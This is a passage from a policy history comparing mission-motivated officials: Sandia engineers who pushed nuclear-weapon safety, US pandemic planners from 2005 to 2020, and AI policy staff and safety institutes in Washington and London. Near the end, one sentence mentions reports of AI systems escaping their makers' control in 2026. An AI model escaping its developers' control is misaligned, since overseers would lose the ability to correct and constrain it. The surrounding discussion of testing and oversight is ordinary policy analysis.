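Safeguards also raised objections about readiness, because any of them might stop a weapon from working in a war. Old F-4 fighters in Europe carried the B61-5, the first bomb with the new safety system, but could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it as late as possible. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the strong link when loading the bomb, so the aircraft stood on alert without one of the bomb's two main protections against an accidental nuclear explosion.

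### How the SRAM-A came off alert

The SRAM-A was a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert, which were ready to take off within minutes. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons, including SRAM-As, caught fire at Grand Forks in North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. The missile was still on alert in February 1988, when Peurifoy, by then a vice president, invited the top nuclear weapons officials to a briefing and got no reply.

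That year Gordon Moe, a former White House adviser, led a review of weapon safety for the Department of Energy and concluded that the risk of an accident was unacceptably high. Peurifoy was its technical adviser and Stevens a consultant, so it was hardly an independent check on their views. Sandia's president then wrote to the department, but softened the draft and addressed it to a less senior official. He got no answer either.

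On 26 April 1989, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague, and Peurifoy briefed him. Glenn asked whether the new Energy Secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem, and said that he and Watkins would soon be travelling together. Moe was then hired to brief Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. Moe insisted that Peurifoy attend, although Peurifoy's boss at first refused to approve the travel money.

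In May 1990, Energy Department officials told the Senate that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut that claim, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported. Two days after the hearing, the Washington Post revealed that the Pentagon had decided to keep the SRAM-A on alert. Cheney took it off alert temporarily in June and permanently in December.

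Congress had meanwhile asked Drell and two other physicists, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the whole stockpile. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), expressed concern that serious problems known for at least a decade had gone unattended, and noted that production of new weapons had taken priority over repairs to old ones. The panel wanted modern protection against accidental nuclear explosions in every weapon, and insensitive explosive in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft, and saw no technical reason to wait. It also questioned the new W88 warhead for submarine missiles, which used ordinary high explosive and sat close to rocket fuel that could detonate.

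### Why they could change new weapons sooner than old ones

The engineers' most valuable resource was probably their control over weapon design. Once they had convinced their own laboratory, they could put strong and weak links into new weapons, and Stevens reports that this was standard for new designs by about 1972. They could only give advice about weapons the military already had.

Engineers' technical authority helped most when they could demonstrate the problem. In 1970 Richard Shay, a civilian safety reviewer, warned that a crew member on a submarine could tamper with the launch circuits of a Polaris missile. The other reviewers who had shared his concern accepted the Navy's proposed fix, leaving Shay the only dissenter. After he showed how easily someone could get through the metal shields around the circuits, the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars, and Shay got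 a pay rise.

Long tenure also mattered. Peurifoy worked at Sandia for 39 years, while the Energy Department office that coordinated the modernisation plan had at least three directors in a decade. But persistence alone was not enough to get the SRAM-A taken off alert, which happened only after a senator, the press and Congress became involved. Peurifoy later said he regretted not having been braver, and he might have got results sooner by going to Congress in the 1970s, though he could also have lost his security clearance and his job. Moe's campaign hurt his career. Stevens believes it displeased the military clients of the firm where Moe was a vice president. Moe left, and later returned as an ordinary staff member.

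### Peurifoy's part and the end of the Cold War

Peurifoy recalled that after he became director, he required every new design to use the new safety system. If Stevens is right, however, the system was already standard in 1972, a year before Peurifoy's promotion. Stevens also credits Spray's team with inventing it and says another engineer, Charles Burks, drafted Fowler's letter. But the surviving correspondence supports Peurifoy's account of the delays and shows that he was still promoting the modernisation plan three years after the letter.

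Stevens helped to develop the system and later worked for Peurifoy as a consultant, so he is not a neutral judge, and he admits that his version of the SRAM-A story is opinionated. He calls the idea that the laboratory directors resolved the matter "nonsensical", and instead credits commitment, perseverance, luck and a leak to the press. This seems unfair to the directors, because even if they were reluctant, their testimony made it much harder for officials to tell Congress that nothing was wrong.

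The end of the Cold War is another explanation. The Drell panel argued that the changing world called for a new balance between safety and military requirements, and Cheney could give up a missile in 1990 that his predecessors might have considered essential. President George H. W. Bush took all American bombers off alert in September 1991, so without the campaign the SRAM-A would probably have stayed on alert only about 15 months longer, which is a small gain for years of effort.

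Sandia's new designs are better evidence of the engineers' influence than the retirement of old weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* reports that by 1995 the government had dealt with most of the Drell panel's concerns, largely by retiring old weapons. The group considered all the weapons that would remain under the START II arms treaty fully protected against accidental nuclear explosions. The end of the Cold War allowed the government to retire so many unsafe weapons, but the remaining ones were safer because Sandia had changed its designs about twenty years earlier.

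No one can say whether the engineers' work prevented an explosion. No American nuclear weapon, including the thousands without strong links, has produced an accidental nuclear explosion. The military had also reduced the danger in 1968 by ending airborne alert flights by bombers carrying nuclear weapons.

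## US pandemic planners from 2005 to 2020

In 2005 a few doctors at the White House began planning for an influenza pandemic. Within two years the federal government had adopted their main idea, that cities should close schools and cancel gatherings before many people fell ill. In early 2020 some of the same people realised that COVID-19 would be very serious and urged officials to act, but the government took weeks to do so. Most of the pandemic planners had moved to other jobs by the time the pandemic came, whereas Peurifoy and his colleagues had stayed at Sandia for decades.

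### A president with a history book

In the summer of 2005, President George W. Bush read an advance copy of *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. He gave it to his homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, and told her that the country needed a national strategy, according to ABC News' *George W. Bush in 2005*. Townsend, already busy with terrorism, hurricanes and wildfires, could hardly believe he wanted to add influenza. Bush later proposed a $7 billion programme.

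*The untold story of the birth of social distancing* (Lipton and Steinhauer, 2020) describes the small team put together by Rajeev Venkayya, Bush's special assistant for biodefence. Richard Hatchett was a cancer doctor who had already advised the White House on biodefence. Carter Mecher was an intensive care doctor who oversaw hospitals in the Southeast for the Department of Veterans Affairs. He knew almost nothing about pandemic policy, but Venkayya wanted someone who understood how a hospital worked. Lisa Koonin worked with them from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

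Mecher did not seek out work on pandemics, so he was hardly mission-motivated when he arrived. But he was still working on them 14 years later, which is better evidence of his motivation.

### School buses and a town of 10,000

A vaccine would take at least six months to produce after a new strain appeared, and antiviral drugs were scarce. So the planners looked for ways to slow an epidemic without medicines, which officials call nonpharmaceutical interventions. Most experts thought these had failed when cities tried them in 1918. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures*, a review by a World Health Organization group, had recently found that social distancing in 1918 did not appear to have reduced transmission dramatically. It noted that nobody seemed to have studied whether the measures had partly worked.

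Mecher then heard from Robert Glass, a scientist at Sandia who modelled complex systems. Glass's 14-year-old daughter Laura had modelled the social contacts at her school for a class project, and he had developed her model further. In their simulated town of 10,000 people, half the population caught the disease if schools stayed open, but only 500 people did if schools closed. Hatchett and Mecher soon measured the width of school bus seats to work out how closely American children sit together.

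They proposed combining several measures, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose each infected person infects two others. A measure that prevents a fifth of infections reduces this to 1.6, and the epidemic keeps growing. Four such measures reduce it to

*2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82*

and the epidemic shrinks, as long as the measures do not all prevent the same infections. They also have to start early. If cases double every three days, a city that waits two weeks will have about 25 times as many.

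### What happened in 17 cities in 1918

The planners tested the idea against the 1918 pandemic. Philadelphia had gone ahead with a parade that drew hundreds of thousands of people, while St. Louis had quickly closed its schools, churches and theatres and suffered far less. Because two cities were too few to prove much, Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007), in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, collected the dates on which 17 US cities introduced 19 kinds of measure. They then compared cities that had introduced several measures early in their epidemics with those that had not.

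The cities that acted early had peak death rates about 50% lower. Their total excess deaths were only about 20% lower, and this difference was less statistically certain. No single measure was associated with a better overall outcome.

The two figures differ because people who avoid infection while schools are closed can still catch the virus when schools reopen, and few cities kept their measures for more than six weeks. Cities that did well at first were at greater risk of a large second wave. Marc Lipsitch, the study's third author, told CIDRAP News (*Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic*, 2007) that slowing transmission was useful mainly to gain time for a vaccine, and that "anything else is just delay". A lower peak can still save lives if it keeps hospitals from running out of beds, but hospitals could do little for influenza patients in 1918.

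Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, objected that nobody knows whether people in 1918 obeyed the rules. Hatchett replied that the outcome mattered more than whether the rules or people's private caution had produced it. That is a good answer if the rules made people cautious, but if frightened people would have stayed at home anyway, the rules achieved little.

Howard Markel, a medical historian working with the CDC's Martin Cetron, studied 43 cities and also concluded that early, combined measures had saved lives. A British and Dutch team modeled 16 cities and estimated that the most successful had cut total deaths by 10% to 30%. But the economist Robert Barro extended Markel's data in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020) and found that the measures flattened the peak but had only a small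 and statistically insignificant effect on total deaths. Even Barry, whose book had alarmed Bush, questioned the historical record for two of the cities, in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007).

### Henderson's objections

The planners' most formidable critic was D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox and had advised Bush on biodefence. He cared about preventing deaths from infectious disease at least as much as they did, so comparing their motivation does not show who was right.

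*Disease Mitigation Measures in the Control of Pandemic Influenza* (Inglesby, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2006), which Henderson co-wrote, set out the case against the measures. It cited a historical review that had found only two American communities that escaped serious harm in 1918, a remote mountain town in Colorado and a naval station on an island, both of which had cut themselves off from the outside world for months. Inglesby and colleagues also argued that no model could predict how people would behave. If schools closed, teenagers might meet at the mall instead. Parents, including nurses and power workers, would have to stay at home, and many poor children would lose the meals they relied on.

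*Economic Cost and Health Care Workforce Effects of School Closures* (Lempel, Epstein and Hammond, 2009) later quantified the objection about parents, estimating that closing every US school for four weeks would cost $10 billion to $47 billion and take 6% to 19% of key health staff away from work.

CDC leaders responded to the disagreement by doing more research and surveying community leaders. On 1 February 2007, the government published the *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance*, which adopted the planners' approach but tied it to the severity of the pandemic, measured by the case-fatality ratio (the share of sick people who die).

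| Category | Case-fatality ratio | Main recommendation | School closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Sick people stay at home | Generally none |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1% to 1% | Sick people stay at home, with other measures if local officials think them justified | Plan for four weeks or less, if used |
| 4 and 5 | 1% or more | Sick people and their households stay at home, schools close and adults reduce contact | Plan for up to 12 weeks |

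The categories probably made the plan easier to accept, much as germ weapons had been easier to give up in 1969 once they were separated from gas. A sceptic could agree to close schools in a pandemic as bad as 1918 without agreeing to close them in a mild one. Officials also responded to some practical objections. Cetron suggested keeping school kitchens open to prepare food for children who depended on free lunches, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity* (2007).

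The evidence for the measures remained thin. In December 2006, an Institute of Medicine committee had concluded that it was almost impossible to say whether they would work. The guidance called the evidence "very limited" and relied on preliminary results from the 1918 research. The journal did not approve Hatchett and Mecher's paper until two weeks after the guidance came out.

Hatchett and Mecher's influence on the guidance is hard to determine. Markel and Cetron were reaching the same conclusion separately, Cetron spoke of "a huge army of people" behind the document, and 14 federal agencies co-sponsored it. Someone else would probably have proposed early school closures. But the proposal was ridiculed at first, and it helped that Hatchett and Mecher were persistent and were working at a president's request.

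### What happened to the White House office

Bush's programme lost momentum after about three years. Tom Bossert, who worked in his White House, told ABC News that the money and staff became harder and harder to justify. The distancing guidance lasted longer, and the government made limited use of it in the 2009 influenza pandemic and published an update in 2017.

The White House's arrangements for pandemics kept changing. President Obama closed one health security office in 2009 (The Daily Signal, *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*) and created another within the National Security Council staff after the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Beth Cameron, a civil servant, led the new office into the first months of the Trump administration, and Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer succeeded her.

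Bossert, by then Trump's homeland security adviser and one of the two people Ziemer reported to, left in April 2018. In May, soon after John Bolton became national security adviser, he merged Ziemer's office with two others that dealt with arms control and weapons of mass destruction. Ziemer left a day after the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed a new Ebola outbreak, according to CSIS's *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*.

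Cameron argued in *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (Washington Post, 2020) that the government lost valuable time in the COVID-19 pandemic because nobody at the White House was clearly in charge of such emergencies. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged office for a year, replied in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office* (2020) that the National Security Council staff had grown far too large and that the merger put related experts together. His team wrote a national biodefence strategy and coordinated the American response to Ebola in Congo.

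The accounts agree on more than their titles suggest. Cameron accepts that biological experts remained at the White House, and Government Executive (2018) mentions one of them, Luciana Borio, who had led epidemic responses at the Food and Drug Administration. The accounts disagree about whether the experts could still reach senior officials. An article in Just Security argues that those who stayed after Ziemer's departure could not, because Bolton had scattered them among people with other priorities.

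Cameron writes that it is impossible to assess the full effect of closing the office. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, told members of Congress that it would be nice to still have the office but that he would not necessarily call closing it a mistake, Riechmann reports in *Trump disbanded NSC pandemic unit that experts had praised*. The office would probably have sped up the work on testing and supplies, but it is less likely to have changed the president's mind about how dangerous the virus was.

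### The Red Dawn emails

By 2020, Venkayya worked at a drug company, Hatchett led an international partnership that funds vaccines, and Mecher was a medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs. That January, Mecher and other veterans of pandemic planning began emailing each other about the new virus in China. They named the email chain "Red Dawn", after a 1984 film about young Americans resisting an invasion. Duane Caneva, the chief medical officer at the Department of Homeland Security, later added more recipients.

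On 28 January, Mecher wrote, "Anyway you cut it, this is going to be bad." In February James Lawler, who had worked in the Bush and Obama White Houses, told hospital executives to expect 96 million infections and as many as 480,000 deaths without an aggressive response. The United States passed 480,000 deaths about a year later, even with restrictions.

Much of the group's best evidence came from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship quarantined off Japan. Almost 700 passengers caught the virus, some while confined to their cabins, and many had no symptoms. On 25 February, Mecher used data from the ship to project up to 1.7 million American deaths, according to American Oversight's *‘We Are Flying Blind’* (2020). The next day, President Trump said the number of American cases would soon be close to zero. On 28 February, Mecher estimated that the country had perhaps two weeks to limit the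 outbreak.

ABC News' *As coronavirus threatened invasion, a new 'Red Dawn' team tried to save America* counts 25 federal officials who were on the email chain at various times. Fauci, the CDC director Robert Redfield and the Surgeon General each received at least one message. Robert Kadlec, the health department's head of emergency preparedness, replied "Eva is this true?!" after reading that a woman without symptoms had infected five relatives. Fauci said he did not pay much attention to the emails.

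### Forty-eight days

States and local authorities had the power to close schools, so none of these recipients could have ordered closures nationwide. Those authorities looked to the CDC for advice and to the president for a sense of how serious the danger was. Trump restricted travel from China on 31 January. On 16 March, 48 days after Mecher's first warning and 20 days after his projection of deaths, Trump asked Americans to avoid groups of more than ten and to work and study at home if they could. Some governors had already closed schools, and California and New York ordered people to stay at home later that week.

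Officials had reasons to hesitate. In mid-February the country had only 13 confirmed cases, and months later Fauci still thought it had been reasonable to call the risk low. The CDC had traced about 850 contacts of early patients and found only two infections, both in spouses. Matthew Hepburn, an army doctor on the chain, worried about overreacting and losing credibility, but concluded that the government should assume a pandemic and scale back if that proved wrong.

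But there were few confirmed cases partly because there was hardly any testing. Public health laboratories found in early February that the CDC's test was unreliable, and a replacement took weeks. This also undermined the 2007 plan, under which communities were to act once a laboratory confirmed a cluster of cases spreading between households. Without a working test, which the planners relied on others to make, a city could have such a cluster and not know it.

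The planners were as knowledgeable and motivated in 2020 as they had been in 2006, but they were in less influential positions. In 2006 the president had asked for a plan, so they could keep going back to reluctant agencies. In 2020 they could email a senior official, who might not read it. In February most of the people with access to Trump thought the immediate risk was low, and those who thought it was high had little or no access to him.

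A White House job might not have been enough, since Trump was reluctant to accept shutdowns, whoever recommended them. But acting even slightly earlier could have mattered. If cases were doubling every three days, starting the measures one week earlier would have meant about a fifth as many infections when they began.

The chain may have been more useful to people outside Washington, D.C. Jeffrey Duchin, the public health officer for Seattle and King County, followed it as the first large American outbreak began in a nearby nursing home. He had some authority to act and could compare what he saw with the experts' warnings, but he later said that "we didn't act quickly enough".

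### Closures that outlasted the plan

The clearest sign of the planners' influence is that states, once they acted, closed schools, banned gatherings and talked about flattening the curve, all of which came from the planners' 2007 doctrine. But China and Italy had already imposed harsher restrictions without American guidance, and many governors would probably have copied those countries even without the planners' work.

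People still disagree about whether these measures did more good than harm. *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, compares US states and finds that those with longer restrictions did not have clearly lower COVID-19 death rates before vaccines arrived. In *An Abundance of Caution* (2025), the journalist David Zweig argues that American officials relied too much on models when they kept schools closed, and that they ignored European countries that reopened schools in spring 2020 without a noticeable rise in infections.

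Comparing states cannot settle the matter, because they differed in their residents' ages, in crowding and in when the virus arrived, and many people stayed at home without an order. The evidence from 1918 has the same weakness. The criticism of school closures is stronger, because Hatchett and Mecher had planned for influenza, which spreads easily among children and can be dangerous to them, whereas COVID-19 rarely made children seriously ill. Henderson's warnings about poor families and working parents also proved largely right.

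Many American schools stayed fully or partly closed for a year, about four times the twelve-week maximum in the 2007 guidance. The planners are not responsible for decisions that went so far beyond their advice, but they gave school boards little guidance on what to do after twelve weeks. Twelve weeks was enough to cover one wave of influenza in a community, but a vaccine would take at least six months, and the COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year.

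## AI policy staff in the US and UK governments

Private donors have done much of the recruiting for AI policy in Washington, whereas the White House recruited its own pandemic planners. Since 2022, these donors have paid for AI specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of them think powerful AI could cause a catastrophe and want the government to take that danger seriously. Researchers at a think tank they fund helped shape a US executive order, which lasted less than fifteen months.

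### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known programme. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, previously recruited staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He met many people who understood the technology but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire.

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot describes how the fellowship works. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, and learn how policy is made and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts. If both sides agree, the fellow works full-time for the host for a year or two, funded by Horizon. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets federal agencies borrow specialists in this way from universities and non-profits.

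Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023. For 2026, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Zwetsloot does not want to pay so much that he attracts people who would later refuse a government salary. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation of their Zambian results supports this reasoning. But a year in a senator's office provides contacts that a company or lobbying firm would pay for, so accepting the salary is only weak evidence of public spirit.

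The Horizon Institute for Public Service says in a job advertisement that it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and another 35 in 2026, and that every fellow has found a host. Another of its advertisements, on Mediabistro, gives the number of fellows placed as more than 100. Horizon's review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, says its programmes have together moved over 150 people into technology policy. These are Horizon's own figures for job placements, and they don't measure influence.

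The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the Defense and Commerce Departments. Congress has 535 voting members, so fifteen offices is a small share, but a few senators do most of the work on AI. Fortune (2023) reported that in October 2023 the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy working on AI or a closely related issue.

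Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave almost $3 million for Horizon's first class of fellows. The foundation is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tax filings summarised in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Of this, $11.8 million, or 39%, came from Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors who do not have to be named in the filings.

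Horizon denies that it has a policy agenda. Zwetsloot says it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies, and one of its first fellows helped run a programme that gave out free COVID tests. So not all of Horizon's fellows are mission-motivated in the sense of wanting to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody has published a count of those who are.

### The reporting rules of October 2023

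On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Doing that many operations would take roughly 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months, if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

Companies also had to describe how they would reduce the model's risks and to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the order never required any particular test.

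The think tank RAND contributed to these rules. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, and a senior scientist, Jeff Alstott, had both worked in Biden's White House. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny about RAND's role, Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited a Politico report that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. RAND's spokesman described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

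Cruz adds that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. Alstott could have persuaded the White House, or he could have recommended ideas that he knew were already in the draft or that many people in the field shared.

The White House would probably have asked companies for some information anyway, because in July 2023 it had already persuaded seven of them to promise to test their models for safety and share what they learned about risks. RAND's staff more likely affected important details, such as which models the rule covered and what companies had to report. A busy official is likely to accept such details from someone who has already written them down, which gives that person what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

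President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn it and had recommended that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress did not pass a replacement before Biden left office.

### The US institute and its three names

The Biden administration also created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department. Companies shared their models with it voluntarily. In April 2024 Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety. He is a clear example of a mission-motivated government employee, having worked at OpenAI and founded a non-profit research group concerned with the risk that people could lose control of AI.

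In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. The centre remained within NIST, and its main task was now to be the AI industry's point of contact for testing and joint research. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

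CAISI's leadership has changed even faster. The administration hired Collin Burns as director in April 2026 and removed him in less than a week, according to *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (24matins, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months without giving a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

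ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. It still publishes general guidance on how to test models, but this does not show which models failed. For example, NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring how much AI helps people with tasks they could not otherwise do.

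Power over CAISI also seems to be moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISI officials will work for Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, as with Oppenheimer's committee, whose report reached Truman but didn't change his mind.

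CAISI has little to enforce. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. A CAISI specialist can find a dangerous ability in a model, but the company decides whether to delay the model.

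### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Labour government that followed renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests AI models, often before companies release them.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, safety organisations abroad use its testing tools, and it has hired skilled people for less than companies would pay them. The count of vulnerabilities comes from the department's own annual report and does not show how many the companies would have found themselves.

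The AI Security Institute also publishes research that companies might not welcome. For example, it found that recent models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This helps governments estimate how long they have to prepare once a company announces a dangerous new ability.

But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute's access to unreleased models is under threat, because the institute has no legal power to demand them and depends on companies' goodwill. That could make its staff cautious, much as in Thomson's effectiveness trap. If they criticise a company harshly, it might not share its next model, and they would then know less about the risks.

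Staff at the AI Security Institute have good access to ministers. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her job is to give advice, whereas Mecher had to hope that a senior official would read his emails. In November the institute's directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

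### The objection to privately funded staff

Critics on the left and right think these arrangements give a small group too much influence over public policy. Their argument has four premises:

1. Private donors pay for some of the people who help write AI policy.
2. The donors and many of these people share a philosophy.
3. They have ties to the AI companies that the policy affects.
4. The public can find out little about the arrangements.

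If all four are true, a rule could serve the beliefs or interests of a few people without voters realising it.

There is strong evidence of private funding for AI policy staff. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND about $16 million in 2023 and CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. But the money does not always reach staff so directly. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes how Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House, where he helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month.

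The shared philosophy is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI a threat to humanity's survival, and Matheny is a prominent figure in the movement. Bordelon told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that even critics of the network consider most of its members true believers. The critics object that money for one set of worries crowds out others, such as privacy and bias, and makes experts reluctant to criticise a possible funder. Some RAND employees had the same worry about their own organisation.

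Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Government staff also often agree with one another. Most people at an environmental agency, for example, probably care about the environment, and few voters would consider that a scandal.

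The ties to AI companies are the most troubling part of the argument. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the Biden administration. His stake had grown to roughly $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Matheny served on a five-member trust that helps oversee Anthropic until he stepped down in December 2023.

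It is less clear that the policies favoured these companies. The AI researcher Deborah Raji, whom The New American quotes, argued that a licensing system would entrench the few large firms able to comply with it. But Biden's order created no licences. Its reporting rules covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so they mainly affected the largest developers, including those with ties to the network, and hardly affected small competitors. The chip limits are a better example for the critics, since Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. But many national security officials with no connection to the company also supported them.

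Disclosure is inconsistent. Horizon names its fellows on its website, but RAND's work on the order became widely known only after Politico obtained a recording of an internal meeting. The terms of Buchanan's appointment became public through a freedom of information request.

### Three replies

Defenders of the fellowships point out that offices choose their own fellows and decide what they work on. A senator can also ignore a fellow's advice. But the offices choose from people Horizon has already selected, and a free expert is hard for an understaffed office to turn down. The defenders' argument is stronger against the claim that donors dictate policy than against the claim that they influence which subjects get attention.

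Other interests pay for government staff too. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff in Biden's science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. Some interests can influence policy without paying for staff. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped persuade Trump not to sign the order in May 2026. If Congress banned fellowships, such people would keep their access to the president, and offices would have fewer experts who could question their claims. But Schmidt's example can equally support stricter rules for everyone.

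The last reply is that elected officials make the decisions. Biden signed the 2023 order and Trump revoked it, and no fellow or think tank could stop either of them. Buchanan says that in the White House he answered only to the president and senior staff. This establishes who had formal authority, but it is weaker evidence about who had real authority, because a president who signs a very long order probably relies on other people to know the details of provisions such as section 4.

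A reasonable compromise would be to keep the fellowships but publish each fellow's funder, previous employer and main subjects, and to keep fellows out of decisions in which a funder has a direct financial interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it is improper for fellows to work on any policy in which their funders have an interest. That rule would be hard to apply to a donor whose interest is preventing a catastrophe, since almost any AI policy could affect the risk of one.

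### What Politico's reporting established

Much of this dispute goes back to Politico's articles of October and December 2023. They showed that Open Philanthropy paid for the fellows, that some of them worked for the senators leading on AI, and that RAND staff contributed to Biden's AI executive order. RAND disputed how much it had contributed, but not that it had made recommendations.

The articles only suggested that this changed policy in the donors' favour. The headline says the network "took over Washington", but the text says the fellows were "potentially" crowding out other worries and benefiting top companies. Involvement in negotiations also does not show influence on their result, and Congress did not pass a major law on frontier AI in 2023 or 2024. When Schreckinger asked Bordelon whether the campaign was altruism or ordinary industry lobbying, Bordelon answered that he did not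 think it was one or the other.

### After an election

The reporting rules were the network's clearest achievement, but also the easiest to undo, because one president can revoke another's order. The US institute survived the change of government, but its priorities changed and it has had trouble keeping a director. Britain's institute also survived a change of governing party, and it now has a new name and apparently more influence. One reason for the difference may be that both British parties saw their institute as a national success, while Republicans associated the US institute with an order they had promised to repeal.

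Most senior AI policy staff left when Biden did. Pirate Wires reports that most of his top AI officials went to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies. Staff who stay under a president they disagree with may put in less effort. Spenkuch and colleagues found this among procurement officers, though the difference was modest.

Fellows in Congress are less exposed to a change of president, especially because they work for both parties. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped, so it is unclear whether the fellow influenced the bill. The bill does show that a Republican could sponsor an idea popular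 among Biden's advisers by presenting it as a matter of competition with China.

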